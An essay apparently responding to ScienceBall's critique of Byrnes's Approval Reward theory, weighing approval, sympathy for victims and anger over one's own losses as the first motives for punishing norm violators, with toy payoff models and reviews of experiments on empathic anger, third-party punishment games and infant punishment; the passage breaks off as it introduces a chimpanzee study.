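Someone might eventually punish a liar by accident, find that it went down well, and do it again. This is a natural suggestion within Byrnes's framework, because reinforcement learning depends on trying things at random. Whether it works depends on how the woman's friends actually react, not on how she expects them to. If each of the four has a 20 per cent chance of reading the scolding favourably, independently of the others, she comes out ahead only when at least two of them do, which happens about 18 per cent of the time, so most people who tried it would regret it. If the real chance is 50 per cent and people have merely been too pessimistic, about 69 per cent of first attempts would turn out well and the habit could spread quickly.

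Accidental punishment also teaches onlookers very little. Someone who scolds people at random is as likely to scold an honest person as a liar, so onlookers can't tell from her scolding what she values. Rewards could correct this if her friends smiled only when she scolded a liar. But then her friends would already be responding to punishment in a way that, under premise 1, we can't assume. Chance can reveal approval that already exists, but it does much less to create the understanding that approval depends on.

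Talking is a better way to begin. If the woman tells the liar "that isn't true, and I hate it when people lie", her friends don't have to infer what she values. They can already know what "hate" means, since a child can learn the word from conversations about other things, such as spinach. A rebuke is also less alarming than a blow. Suppose it lowers her payoff by only 0.2, and a friend who takes it badly contributes −0.5 instead of −2. Her expected payoff becomes 14p − 2.2, which is positive once p exceeds about 0.16. At the starting value of 0.2, her expected payoff is 0.6, so she speaks up without having seen any examples.

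This is a way out of the argument, because criticism is already a form of norm enforcement. Harsher punishments could develop from it as people got used to hearing complaints about lying and seeing who made them. There is some evidence that people see mild and severe punishment as having similar effects. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment to be as effective as a harmful one, provided it communicates. But that result concerns the expected effect of punishment, not whether a friend would approve of the punisher.

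Anybody can say she hates lying, so friends may discount the rebuke. If they give it only 1 unit of approval instead of 3, the threshold rises to about 0.37 and the first rebuke is no longer worthwhile. She could also praise honesty over dinner, with no liar present and no risk of a quarrel. Someone who wants only approval needs a reason to prefer the confrontation. The obvious reason is that it looks more sincere because it is riskier, but this again requires friends who understand that.

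Thanks from the person who benefits from the punishment may be the most serious difficulty for ScienceBall's conclusion. Suppose a shopper makes a queue-jumper go to the back. The woman the queue-jumper pushed in front of gets her place back and is grateful, whatever she thinks the shopper values. Byrnes treats wanting credit for helping someone as one of the most direct effects of Approval Reward, so the shopper could act for approval alone, even if he expected no one to infer a norm from what he did. In the toy model, thanks worth more than 5 would outweigh the expected loss from four puzzled friends. If only the grateful woman were watching, thanks worth more than 1 would be enough.

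ScienceBall's "must" is therefore too strong for violations that hurt someone who can thank the punisher. It is safer where nobody benefits, as when a man mocks a stranger's jeans. Onlookers may also learn the wrong lesson from punishment that earns thanks. Someone who punishes in order to be thanked will punish whoever harms the people she wants to please, so her behaviour shows whose side she is on. Onlookers can't tell whether she objects to queue-jumping itself until a friend of hers does it. Punishment that begins this way looks more like loyalty than the enforcement of a general rule, and people would still have to move from one to the other.

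### Punishers who don't mean it

ScienceBall's phrase "for a while" points to a problem that arises later in the process. Once people know that punishing liars wins approval, even those who don't care about honesty have a reason to do it. If enough of them do, punishing liars stops being good evidence that the punisher values honesty.

In Byrnes's model, wanting approval does not by itself make someone insincere. The student who criticises cheating to please his teacher may come to see himself as honest and act accordingly, and then the teacher is right about him. The problem is people who denounce lying but still lie in private. To see how they would affect the signal, suppose friends learn what proportion of punishers are sincere, p settles at that proportion, and friends react as badly to a hypocrite as to a bully. When the proportion drops below 0.45, punishing starts to leave hypocrites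 worse off, so they stop doing it.

The outcome then depends on whether anyone has a reason to punish other than approval. Suppose sincere people dislike lying enough to get an extra 4 from scolding a liar. They will continue until p drops below 0.25, so between 0.25 and 0.45 only they will punish. As the hypocrites stop, the proportion of sincere punishers rises, and p rises with it until hypocrites start punishing again. This limits hypocrisy, and the practice survives. But if approval is everyone's only reason, sincere people and hypocrites all stop at 0.45. With nobody left to restore its credibility, punishment could disappear and leave the group where it began. A motive other than approval would therefore help sustain enforcement as well as start it.

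This assumes that friends will recognize hypocrites, which may take years. It may also be too harsh on hypocrites, since a friend who sees through the performance might feel flattered. People do seem to take a punisher's interests into account. In an experiment with 361 people, Radkani and colleagues varied whether punishing would leave the authority worse or better off. The more an authority's choice went against its own interests, the less selfish participants thought it was. But the benefits in those stories were direct and did not include admiration, so the experiment doesn't show whether observers also give less credit to people who punish to look good.

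### In evolution, in a community and in childhood

ScienceBall asks us to suppose that nobody knows that people punish what they dislike, but doesn't specify when that might have been. How strong the argument is depends on whether it is about the human species, a particular community or a single child.

A whole population could have lacked examples of punishment only in the distant evolutionary past, when expectations of approval mattered least. If some of our ancestors had inherited a tendency to lash out at thieves, they would have lashed out without expecting anyone's approval, and natural selection would have preserved or removed the tendency according to its effects. The argument gives no reason to think this couldn't happen, although evolutionary models raise a separate problem about whether a tendency that puts punishers at a disadvantage could spread. If premise 3 is right, the argument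 does rule out a species that acquired only Approval Reward and then learned to punish from experience.

Early punishment may not have needed third parties. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* (2023) describes collective hunts in which hunters who stop a greedy companion are acting on their own behalf. Anyone watching could have learned that people turn on those who do things they dislike, which is the knowledge missing in premise 3.

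A community that adopts a new norm has a much easier time, because its members already know about punishment from other norms. If a group of skateboarders begins to despise a brand of shoe, the first one to mock it can count on his friends to understand what he means, though he can't be sure that they despise it too. The daxing experiments closely resemble this case, because they presented experienced observers with an unfamiliar act.

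Further examples don't always help. Radkani and colleagues told participants about an authority that harshly punished daxing on four days in a row. One group began by believing that daxing was wrong, and another was unsure but trusted the authority. By the end, these two groups agreed almost exactly that daxing was wrong. A third group began by believing that daxing was harmless. After the same four punishments, it was still about 2 points away from the first group, and the two now disagreed about the authority's motives as well. The toy model counts only cases that confirm the link, but whether a case confirms anything depends partly on what the observer already thinks of the act. In a divided community, a person who punishes for approval may please one half of her audience and alienate the other, however often people have seen it done.

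Children see many examples of punishment. A toddler with an older brother may see him told off three times in a morning, which is all the toy model requires. By the time she is old enough to scold anyone, she could do it purely for approval, even if someone in the remote past had to start for another reason. She does have to learn that others would approve of her scolding too. Adults who scold children for hitting often tell them not to tell tales, so a child might conclude that only adults may punish.

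It is less clear how much of this the child has to learn. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Heyes says the prevailing theory is that humans genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialised for dealing with rules. Heyes proposes a cultural-evolutionary alternative, which defines normativity by what people do: complying, enforcing and commenting. If the prevailing theory is right, the child might understand punishment with very few examples, and premise 3 would be wrong about her. If Heyes is right, the child may need the examples, but they are all around her. Six-month-old infants already look longer when a bystander attacks the victim of a shove than when the bystander attacks the shover, which suggests that they find the attack on the victim more surprising. They have had little time to learn this from watching people punish. But an infant could expect an attacker to be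 attacked without understanding what the punisher values, and Radkani and colleagues leave open whether children infer those values as adults do.

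## Sympathy for victims as the first motive to punish

People who punished before anyone expected approval for it must have had another motive. For violations that hurt someone, ScienceBall suggests that this motive was Sympathy Reward combined with means-end reasoning. Means-end reasoning is doing something unrewarding in itself because you expect it to bring about something you want, such as swallowing foul-tasting medicine to get well.

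### From a friend's distress to a scolding

Suppose an older boy takes Leo's lunch every day while Leo's friend Mia watches. Leo's distress is unpleasant for her. She expects the boy to come back tomorrow and thinks he might stop if taking the lunch became unpleasant for him too, so she shouts at him in front of the whole table. She would have the same reason to shout even if she expected no one to admire her for it and Leo never learned why the thefts had stopped.

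Suppose, with invented numbers, that each further theft would cause Mia 3 units of distress, that she expects four more thefts, and that shouting would itself cause her 2 units. If q is the chance that shouting ends the thefts, her expected gain from shouting is 12q − 2, which is positive when q is above about 0.17. Onlookers' opinions don't affect this calculation, so ScienceBall's argument against approval doesn't apply to it. But if the boy is moving away tomorrow, shouting can't prevent any thefts, and she expects to lose 2 units however frightening she is. Sympathy combined with means-end reasoning can therefore explain punishment that prevents harm, but not punishment for a harm that is over and won't recur.

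To punish out of sympathy, Mia only needs to know that people avoid what hurts or embarrasses them. She can learn that from burning her own fingers, even if nobody in her group has ever punished anyone. Someone who punishes for approval needs to know much more, because they have to predict what an onlooker will conclude about their values. Mia may not even begin by planning a punishment. If she grabs the boy's arm to get the lunch back, she is only defending Leo. If the boy then stays away, she learns that rough treatment can prevent the next theft.

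ScienceBall took the idea from Byrnes, who had used it for another purpose when considering a machine whose friend-or-enemy setting always stays on "friend", so that it would never enjoy anybody's suffering. Byrnes isn't worried that such a machine would be too gentle to stand up to bullies, because sympathy for the victims and means-end reasoning would give it reason enough to fight them without spite. (He does worry that lacking a major human emotion might make it worse at simulating that emotion in others.) His remark is about what sympathy could achieve in a mind that plans well, whereas people who confront bullies are also capable of spite and may be relying on it.

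People can upset someone out of concern for them, as when a father frightens his daughter about traffic to keep her safe. Lopez-Perez, Gummerum and Howells, in *Cruel to be Kind*, call this "altruistic affect worsening". They hypothesised that people do it when, among other conditions, they feel concern for someone and the unpleasant emotion would help that person achieve a goal. Mia has to go further, because she upsets the boy for Leo's benefit.

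Sympathy also does not solve the free-rider problem. If a teacher shouts at the boy instead, Leo keeps his lunch, and Mia feels the same relief without having to confront the boy herself. Someone who wants approval, by contrast, has to scold him herself, because nobody will admire her for what a teacher did. Sympathy should therefore lead to punishment most reliably when the observer is the only person able to help or cares about the victim far more than the other bystanders.

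### Anger on the victim's behalf

Mia might also shout without any plan, because seeing Leo robbed makes her furious. Psychologists call this empathic anger. Like the planned scolding, it begins with concern for a victim, but it should lead to punishment in more situations. An angry friend may still want to hurt the boy on the day he moves away, when punishing him would do no good and a planner would have no reason to do it.

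This kind of anger fits Byrnes's model, because the boy causes Mia's unpleasant feelings, as Sally did for the child without juice. Empathic anger would then work much like anger at one's own losses, except that the loss is Leo's and Mia feels bad because he does.

Vitaglione (1998), in *Empathic anger is a predictor of punishing and helping behaviors*, developed measures of how prone people are to empathic anger and how much of it they feel at a given moment. In the fourth of five studies, people who felt more of it were more likely both to help a victim and to punish the transgressor. In the fifth, which measured how much time people would volunteer, Vitaglione reports an effect only on helping. Vitaglione and Barnett (2003), in *Assessing a New Dimension of Empathy*, also linked empathic anger to both responses, but they measured the desire to help or punish. Wanting an aggressor punished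 is easier than giving up time to see it done, so these results are better evidence that empathic anger exists than that it would have produced the first punishments.

Batson, Kennedy and colleagues (2007), in *Anger at unfairness*, asked whether unfairness makes people angry if they don't care about the victim. They distinguished empathic anger from personal anger, a response to harm to oneself, and from moral outrage, a response to the violation of a moral standard. In a preliminary experiment and a main one, they varied who was treated unfairly and whether participants felt empathy for that person. Participants judged the treatment just as unfair when the victim was a stranger as when they were the victims themselves, but they became angry mainly when they were the victims or cared about the victim.

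This supports ScienceBall's suggestion in one respect. If recognising unfairness isn't enough to make bystanders angry, concern for the victim may have first made them care about violations that didn't affect them. In *Will Moral Outrage Stand Up?*, O'Mara, Jackson and colleagues (2010) found a similar result when they measured retaliation as well as reported anger. Either the participant or a stranger missed out on a favourable experience, for fair or unfair reasons. The responses fitted personal anger and revenge, and O'Mara and colleagues concluded that how common and powerful moral outrage is had been exaggerated.

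These results also limit how much sympathy can explain. Fukuno's *被害者が同胞だから怒るのか* (roughly, "Are people angry because the victim is one of their own?") reviews experiments in which people were angrier when the victim belonged to their own group. Mia's anger about Leo fits this pattern. A shopper who scolds a queue-jumper on behalf of a woman he has never met fits it less well, unless he starts to feel for her as he watches. He might, since Batson's participants could feel concern for someone they encountered in an experiment, but then he would intervene only if her plight moved him.

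### Dishonesty and its consequences

Landmann and Hess (2016), in *What elicits third-party anger?*, came to a different view of moral outrage. They objected that earlier studies hadn't varied the wrongness of an act independently of its harm to others, so they designed newspaper articles that did. In one, an elderly couple makes an investment on a bank assistant's advice, and it collapses. Either the assistant knows about the risk and earns a premium on the sale, or even experts haven't recognised the risk. The couple either loses a lot of money or waits and gets it all back.

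In their first study, 138 visitors to a university open day in Berlin each read one version. They were angrier when the assistant had been dishonest (3.24 versus 2.39 on a five-point scale), but whether the couple had lost money made no significant difference. After setting aside the other factors, dishonesty accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in anger, and the couple's loss for about 1 per cent. Compassion, by contrast, was higher when the couple lost money (2.88 versus 2.34), and the assistant's honesty didn't affect it.

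Participants then chose how to divide some imaginary money with the assistant. At one extreme, both would receive €120. At the other, the participant would receive only €60 so that the assistant got nothing. Participants punished the dishonest assistant more, though this effect was smaller than the one on anger (6 per cent). The couple's loss again made no significant difference, even though sympathy for the couple rose with it.

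In the second study, 89 psychology students read the banking article and another about researchers who wrongly reported that a drug worked. The researchers had either faked the results or made an honest mistake, and the drug was for either high blood pressure or wrinkles. Dishonesty again made people angrier in both stories, although in the banking story it no longer had a significant effect on punishment.

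The drug story separated the two feelings more clearly. Participants punished the researchers more when they had faked results, and they were willing to give more money to patients with high blood pressure than to those who wanted smoother skin. Using statistical analysis, Landmann and Hess traced the harsher punishment to anger and the larger donations to compassion. The more serious condition also aroused somewhat more anger, but that difference was no longer significant once they controlled for how close participants felt to the patients.

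ScienceBall could reply that someone who reasons from sympathy should consider future victims too. A dishonest adviser will probably cheat the next couple, whereas an adviser who made the same mistake as every expert probably won't do it again. Dishonesty would then matter more than whether this couple got their money back. This is a fair explanation of why dishonesty mattered so much, but it fits the punishment less well. Taking imaginary money from the assistant would not protect the next couple, so people who were only trying to prevent harm had no reason to give up €60 to do it.

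The results may be compatible with Batson's, because Landmann and Hess varied how badly things turned out for the victims but not whether readers cared about them. Even readers who learned that the couple had recovered everything reported some compassion. They may have been angry at the assistant because he deceived people they felt for. If so, concern for the victim would determine whether a wrong makes someone angry, and the size of the loss would matter less. Testing this would require an experiment that varies empathy, as Batson did, and separately varies dishonesty and harm.

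### When observers can help the victim instead

A sympathetic observer often has better options than punishment. Mia could share her own lunch. If sharing made her 1 unit a day worse off but removed 2 of the 3 units of distress, her net gain would be 1 unit a day, or 4 over the four days she has in mind. Shouting would then be better only if 12q − 2 exceeded 4, which requires a chance of success, q, above one half. The easier it is to help Leo directly, the more effective punishment must be for a sympathetic observer to prefer it.

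Leliveld, van Dijk and van Beest (2012) investigated how empathic concern affects this choice in *Punishing and compensating others at your own expense*. Leliveld's doctoral thesis, *Ethics in economic decision-making* (2009), describes an experiment on the same question. First, 73 people completed a seven-item questionnaire about how much they feel for people less fortunate than themselves. They each received 50 chips and saw that Person A had kept 80 of 100 chips and given 20 to Person B. They could then keep their chips, spend some to punish A, or spend some to compensate B. Each chip spent took three from A or gave three to B.

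| | Punished A | Compensated B | Kept the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower empathic concern** (36 people) | 17 | 8 | 11 |
| **Higher empathic concern** (37 people) | 9 | 19 | 9 |

Empathic concern made little difference to whether people spent chips. Of the 36 people with less concern, 25 spent some, as did 28 of the 37 with more. But people with less concern chose punishment about twice as often as compensation, and people with more did the opposite. Among the 53 who spent chips, each additional point on the questionnaire multiplied the odds of choosing compensation over punishment by 2.75.

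This is some evidence against the idea that sympathy drives punishment, but it doesn't refute ScienceBall. Taking chips from A did nothing for B, so means-end reasoning would lead a sympathetic person to compensate B instead. Most people with high concern who spent anything did so. The experiment did not include a case like Leo's, in which punishing the offender might protect the victim. It did show that some people punish even when they could help the victim directly for the same price. The 17 people with lower concern who punished probably had a motive other than sympathy.

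In an earlier experiment, Leliveld let people divide their spending between punishment and compensation. On average, they spent about 10 chips on punishment and 9 on compensation, a difference that was not significant. Individuals differed, however. Thirty-six per cent spent the same on each, another 36 per cent spent more on punishment, and 27 per cent spent more on compensation. Many people therefore respond to an unfair split by doing both, perhaps because they are sorry for the victim and annoyed with the person who treated them unfairly.

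In *Retributive versus compensatory justice*, Van Prooijen (2010) asked participants how much money an offender should pay his victim. They recommended larger sums when the question presented the payment as punishment than when it presented the same payment as compensation. This is a sign of the second motive, because if participants had cared only about the victim, the compensation wording should have led to sums at least as large. The wording may also have changed what participants were estimating, because compensation suggests an amount equal to the loss, while a punishment can exceed it.

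Someone who punishes for a victim's sake should also care what the victim wants. PsyPost reports a New York University study in which players responded to unfair divisions of $10 by accepting them, punishing the other player, splitting the money equally or claiming compensation. Co-author Jay Van Bavel said that third parties made decisions "at odds with the wishes of victims". The third parties may still have felt sympathy. An observer who would want revenge may assume that the victim does too, when she only wants her money back. But when sympathetic observers misjudge how to help, their sympathy will be hard to distinguish from their own wish to punish.

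Compassion might reduce punishment overall. According to a University of Wisconsin–Madison report on studies in *PLoS ONE*, compassion, including compassion cultivated through training, may lead people to help victims more than punish wrongdoers. The researcher Helen Weng adds that "any action" of either kind can arise from compassion. ScienceBall needs only the weaker claim that compassion can lead to punishment, because a few sympathetic punishers might be enough to set an example for everyone else. Urbanska (2019) describes a wide scientific consensus that concern for victims makes people more likely to compensate them, but there seems to be no such consensus about punishment.

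### Concern for victims and harsher punishment

Other research does link sympathy with the severity of punishment. Camara, Sel and Hanel (2025), in *When empathy leads to aggression*, showed people short sequences of pictures in which one person hurt another deliberately or by accident. Viewers rated from 0 to 100 how sorry they felt for each person, how mean the perpetrator was, and how harshly they would punish the perpetrator. The first study had 110 participants, mostly students, and the second had 310 people recruited online.

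The more sorry people felt for the victim of a deliberate attack, the harsher the punishment they recommended. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, the standardised effect was about 0.70 in the first study and 0.61 in the second. The judgement that the perpetrator was mean accounted for a little under half of this association in the first study and about three quarters in the second. This looks more like empathic anger than a calculation about preventing harm.

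The evidence can't show that sympathy came first. Camara and colleagues did not vary how much people cared about the victim, and the same participants gave all the ratings after watching the same scene. Someone who thought a shove looked especially violent would probably give high scores for the victim's plight, the attacker's meanness and the punishment. People may also feel sorrier for a victim because they already dislike the attacker. Participants also risked nothing by giving their ratings, whereas Mia risks a fight.

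The second study also measured callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of concern about hurting others. Concern for the victim was less strongly linked to punishment among people who scored higher on these traits. However, Camara and colleagues report that these people favoured harsher punishment overall for deliberate harm. As in Leliveld's experiment, some of the people most willing to punish were apparently among the least likely to do so out of sympathy.

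Leliveld's participants with the most empathic concern avoided punishment, while those of Camara and colleagues recommended more of it. Leliveld's participants could compensate the victim, but those of Camara and colleagues could not. Someone who wants to do something for a victim may recommend punishment if that is the only option. Group loyalty may matter too. Camara and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Lu and McKeown in which people with more empathic concern were more willing to punish unfair outsiders than to compensate members of their own group. If concern for the offender normally keeps empathic people from punishing, it may do so less when the offender is an outsider.

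If people mainly punish outsiders who hurt their friends, onlookers will see the punishment as loyalty rather than enforcement of a general rule. They would see punishment that earns thanks the same way. Punishing outsiders would still support ScienceBall's argument, because everyone would learn that people punish what they dislike.

### Looking away and pitying the offender

Mia could also spare herself by sitting where she can't see Leo, which is easier than shouting or sharing her lunch. Suppose the effort of moving is as bad for her as 0.5 units of distress, and moving puts him completely out of her mind. She then avoids all 12 units of distress for a net gain of 11.5, more than the 10 she would gain from a scolding that was certain to work. A person who only wanted to stop feeling bad would move.

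The more overwhelming another person's distress feels, the more appealing it is to shut it out. Byrnes compares this to litter in a park. Someone might pick up a single piece that spoils the view, but if there is a whole dumpster's worth, he will go and sit somewhere else. Strong sympathy could therefore produce less punishment than moderate sympathy, especially when the victim's situation looks hopeless. Cairo (2020), in *Empathic Anger and Personal Anger in Response to Fairness Violations*, draws a related distinction from earlier research between compassionate concern, which often leads people to make sacrifices to help, and distress at someone's suffering, which leads to help that requires little sacrifice and is for the helper's own benefit.

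One possible reply is that Mia can't stop thinking about Leo, because anxiety can hold a person's attention on something unpleasant. Byrnes adds that love, and a general drive to think about other people, may keep her from turning away. She may also have learned to want Leo to be happy as an end in itself, so leaving the table would give her relief but not what she wants. Byrnes's other explanation is the pleasure of imagining being admired for compassion. This would make approval part of the explanation again, but ScienceBall's objection doesn't rule it out, because Mia can expect people to admire kindness without ever having seen anyone punished.

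Mia could also stop feeling sympathy for Leo by changing her mind about him. If she decides that he was annoying the older boy, or wasn't hungry anyway, she no longer has a reason to act. Blaming Leo would even turn her sympathy into support for the older boy.

Her sympathy may extend to the older boy too, so she may feel bad if he bursts into tears when she shouts. If his distress lowers her payoff by another 1.5, her expected gain from shouting falls to 12q − 3.5, and shouting beats sharing her lunch only if q is above about 0.63. A bully who can cry on demand may therefore avoid many scoldings. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that anyone who cares about another person's wellbeing can be manipulated through the emotions that person shows.

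Pity for the offender seems weak when the harm is deliberate. In the studies by Camara and colleagues, participants' concern for deliberate attackers averaged 17 out of 100 in the first study and 11 in the second, compared with 62 and 67 for their victims. Concern for the attackers also did not reliably explain any of the link between concern for victims and the punishment participants recommended. But the attackers in those pictures were not suffering, whereas a punisher sees what her punishment does. If other people's distress upsets her, she may find it harder to go on the more severe the punishment is.

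Sympathy is therefore most plausible as the first motive to punish when the punishment is mild, it protects someone close to the punisher from repeated harm, and direct help is difficult. These conditions are common enough in families and small groups that someone would have faced them before approval mattered. Sympathy doesn't explain why a man would mock a stranger's skinny jeans, because there is no victim to sympathize with.

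## Anger over one's own losses as the first motive to punish

In reply to ScienceBall, Byrnes revised his account to propose that people first punish because someone has made their own lives worse, whether or not they care about any other victim. They start punishing for approval only once everyone is familiar with that kind of anger. He has proposed similar two-step explanations of social status and laughter, in which a pattern of behaviour starts for non-social reasons and people then learn to use it.

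### A quarrel over dinner

Byrnes imagines two sisters whose parents have to choose one dinner for the family. Alice prefers pizza and Beth prefers sushi. Alice's taste for pizza has nothing to do with other people, but Beth's lobbying for sushi makes Alice more likely to have a worse evening. Byrnes proposes that Alice's brain responds by moving Beth away from "friend" and towards "enemy". At the extreme, Alice becomes visibly angry, enjoys seeing Beth upset and wants to pick a fight with her, so Alice punishes Beth.

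The family has no rule against sushi, so Alice isn't enforcing a norm. She doesn't need an audience or a plan to snap at Beth, and she may well do it after the sushi has arrived.

In the second step, other people learn from quarrels like this one. They notice that when one person treats another as an enemy, the other has usually done something the first sees as bad, so they start using anger as a clue to what people dislike. Suppose that Carol deeply admires Doris, who prizes honesty. Carol can please Doris by being honest. If Ella lies and Carol gets angry with her, Doris will recognise the pattern and infer that Carol strongly favours honesty. Carol expects this, so getting angry at Ella appeals to her even if the lie did Carol no harm.

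Byrnes adds an optional last step, in which Carol works up real anger by controlling what she pays attention to. She might make herself furious by dwelling on how smug Ella looked. But he thinks Carol may sometimes feel that it is right to do what an angry person would do, without being very angry herself. A bystander's anger is therefore poor evidence that the bystander isn't motivated by a wish for approval, because that wish could have produced the anger.

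In a comment under *Social drives 1*, Byrnes compares the desire to make someone suffer to hunger, because both fade once satisfied. A man who knocks out his opponent in a bar fight usually feels satisfied and doesn't go on kicking him for hours. Byrnes doesn't claim that the desire takes more suffering to satisfy after a worse offence, but if it does, angry people would punish roughly in proportion to how much they minded the offence, even if they had no idea of justice. Onlookers could then learn to judge how strongly someone objects to an act from how harshly she responds.

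### What remains of the objection

ScienceBall argued that people who wanted only approval would never start punishing. Byrnes avoids this conclusion by dropping the assumption that approval is the only motive, which is the condition in the fourth premise. He keeps the third premise, that people have to learn from examples what punishment reveals about the punisher. Carol can count on Doris to understand her because both have seen people like Alice lose their tempers.

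His reply is closer to a concession than a rebuttal. In the original argument, the wish for approval led people to enforce norms as directly as it led them to follow norms. In his reply, that wish is the second cause of enforcement, and it depends on anger to make punishment meaningful. Approval still matters because it explains why Carol gets involved in something that doesn't affect her.

The argument is also missing a step. Alice is angry about her own loss. If Doris had only ever seen people get angry about their own losses, she might conclude that Ella's lie had somehow harmed Carol. To conclude that Carol values honesty, Doris has to move from "people attack those who harm them" to "people attack those who do things they dislike". Byrnes describes the pattern the second way from the start.

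This generalisation is probably easy to make, because onlookers often can't tell what an angry person has lost. A child who hears her father shout at a neighbour about loud music learns that he hates the music, but may never find out whether he was trying to sleep. In the toy model with four friends, three confirming cases were enough to make scolding a liar worthwhile, but family quarrels about food would count as confirming cases only if onlookers generalised from them in this way.

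ScienceBall replied that the two-step model "sounds plausible", pending an account of how the friend-or-enemy setting changes.

### How a sister becomes an enemy

The missing account matters because Beth is Alice's sister, and sisters often get angry with each other over small things. That would be hard to explain if the setting worked like a running total. Suppose years of shared jokes and favours have brought Beth to +10. If lobbying for sushi subtracts 2, she is still a friend at +8, and Alice should be sorry to see her disappointed. A stranger who starts near zero would drop to about −2 for the same offence and become an enemy. People would then punish strangers for trifles, but their families only after a long series of injuries.

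Byrnes's view that the setting can change within seconds fits siblings better. Alice sees Beth as an enemy while thinking about the lobbying, and as her sister again when Beth makes her laugh. Quarrels would then be frequent and short. But if the setting can change that easily, the theory doesn't predict when a loss will make someone angry enough to punish. It would have to specify, for example, whether the other person must have caused the loss or need only be a reminder of it.

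### Players who lose money and players who watch

Much of the evidence on punishment comes from games in which people can pay to reduce another player's earnings. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2003; first published in *Nature* in 2002), Fehr and Gaechter report that cooperation flourishes when players can punish those who don't cooperate, and breaks down when they can't. Punishing costs the players money and brings them no material gain. Fehr and Gaechter conclude that negative emotions towards the defectors are the immediate cause of the punishment.

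That sounds like Byrnes's first step, but it is unclear whose losses anger the punishers. In a simple game of this type, with invented numbers, four players have $20 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally. If three of them put in everything and the fourth puts in nothing, the pot grows from $60 to $120 and each player receives $30. The fourth also keeps his $20. If he had contributed it, everyone would have ended up with $40, so he has made each of the others $10 poorer. A player who punishes him could be defending the group or avenging her own $10 loss. *Immoralistic Chimps*, a commentary on punishment in animals and people, raises the same difficulty.

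Byrnes's account needs only revenge for one's own losses. A different game, which Fehr and Fischbacher used in 2004, challenges his account more because the punisher has lost nothing. One player, the "dictator", decides how much of a sum of money to give to a passive recipient, and a third player can then pay to reduce the dictator's money. Many third players do pay. If bystanders punish this readily, punishment need not have started with anger over a personal loss.

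Pedersen, Kurzban and McCullough (2013), in *Do humans really punish altruistically?*, argue that features of the standard game exaggerate how willing bystanders are to punish. The third player's only choice is whether to punish and how much, so every mistake counts as punishment. The recipient sees the result, which gives the punisher an audience. Third players also usually decide in advance how to respond to each possible division, from fair to very unfair. This may suggest to them that the experimenter expects their answers to vary, and it requires them to predict their anger before they have seen anything unfair. People who report anger also tend to report envy, and earlier studies hadn't separated the two.

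Pedersen and colleagues designed a game without these features for 315 students at the University of Miami. Each student sat alone at a computer and believed they were playing with two other people, but a program made the other players' decisions. All three players began with $5. In the first round, the dictator took either $4 or nothing from the recipient. The student was either the recipient or a witness.

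Everyone received another $5 for the second round. The student could now give the former dictator money, do nothing, or pay 25 cents for every dollar removed from him. The third player was absent and couldn't see what happened, and the instructions never mentioned punishment.

Pedersen and colleagues paid particular attention to students who removed at least $4, because a smaller penalty would have left the dictator with a profit. They also described the game to 538 people online and 394 other students, and asked them to predict what they would do and feel. The table shows the responses to unfair dictators, with anger rated from 0 to 5 and statistically adjusted for envy.

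| | Victims who removed $4 or more | Witnesses who removed $4 or more | Victims' anger | Witnesses' anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Played the game** (students) | 13 of 61 (21%) | 2 of 65 (3%) | 1.28 | 0.53 |
| **Imagined it** (online) | 31 of 148 (21%) | 22 of 137 (16%) | 2.04 | 1.59 |
| **Imagined it** (students) | 9 of 101 (9%) | 5 of 85 (6%) | 1.44 | 1.43 |

In the real game, witnesses were hardly angrier at an unfair dictator than at a fair one (0.53 versus 0.41). Eleven of the 65 paid to remove something, but overall the amount they removed or gave didn't differ significantly from zero. Victims punished significantly more than witnesses did. The difference in anger between witnesses and victims wasn't due to different moral judgements, because both had similar views of how fair and how wrong the dictator's behaviour was.

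This is good evidence for the first step. People who had lost $4 themselves were angry, though only about a third of them retaliated. Most of those who had seen a stranger lose it were not angry and did not retaliate. The victims didn't know how many rounds there would be, so some may have punished to get better treatment later. The experiment shows that a personal loss makes punishment more likely, but it can't show whether the victims enjoyed the dictator's loss, which Byrnes's model requires.

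The imagined games help to explain why other researchers found so much anger among bystanders. Witnesses in both imagined games predicted much more anger than witnesses in the real one reported. Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference to people being bad at predicting their own feelings. Byrnes could add that people enjoy picturing themselves standing up to a cheat, especially when they give up nothing to do it. Landmann and Hess, who found that readers were angry at a dishonest bank assistant, also relied on a written story and imaginary money.

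However, the results of the real game fit poorly with Byrnes's claim that people constantly reward themselves by imagining their friends' approval. A witness alone at a computer could have imagined telling her friends how she had dealt with a cheat. Removing $4 from the cheat would have cost her only $1, yet 63 of the 65 witnesses removed less than $4 or nothing at all. Byrnes can reply that imagined approval may be worth less than a dollar, but then an actual audience would have to supply most of the motive for punishment that costs the punisher money.

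Pedersen and colleagues did not test the objectionable features one at a time, so we can't tell which matters most. They mention an earlier experiment in which third players could reward as well as punish. It still found a little punishment of dictators who gave none of their $10, although the participants knew their decisions might not take effect. They also cite work by Carpenter and Matthews in which people spent very little on punishment once revenge was no longer a possible motive. They accept that people sometimes punish on others' behalf. Their results concern anonymous strangers and a few dollars, and a witness might react differently if the victim were her brother.

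### Punishment by infants

Research on infants provides some evidence against the idea that the first motive to punish comes only from personal loss. In *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) showed eight-month-olds figures on a monitor that tracked their gaze. If an infant looked steadily at one of the figures, a stone fell and crushed it. Across five experiments with 120 infants, the researchers found that infants used their gaze to punish figures that had behaved antisocially towards others.

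The infants had lost nothing, and they can hardly have expected admiration for crushing a cartoon character. If they understood what their gaze did and wanted the result, then some motive to punish on others' behalf appears before children have had much chance to learn from quarrels. That motive might be a form of sympathy or a specialised instinct. But looking takes no effort and carries no risk, whereas the adult witnesses had to give up money. A faint wish to see a bully harmed could be enough to make an infant look but too weak to make an adult pay.

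### Chimpanzees that retaliate only for themselves

Adults have spent their lives among people who punish for approval, so their behaviour doesn't easily show what anger alone would do. Chimpanzees may show this more clearly. In *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees*, Riedl, Jensen and colleagues (2012) tested whether chimpanzees punish thefts from others as well as from themselves.

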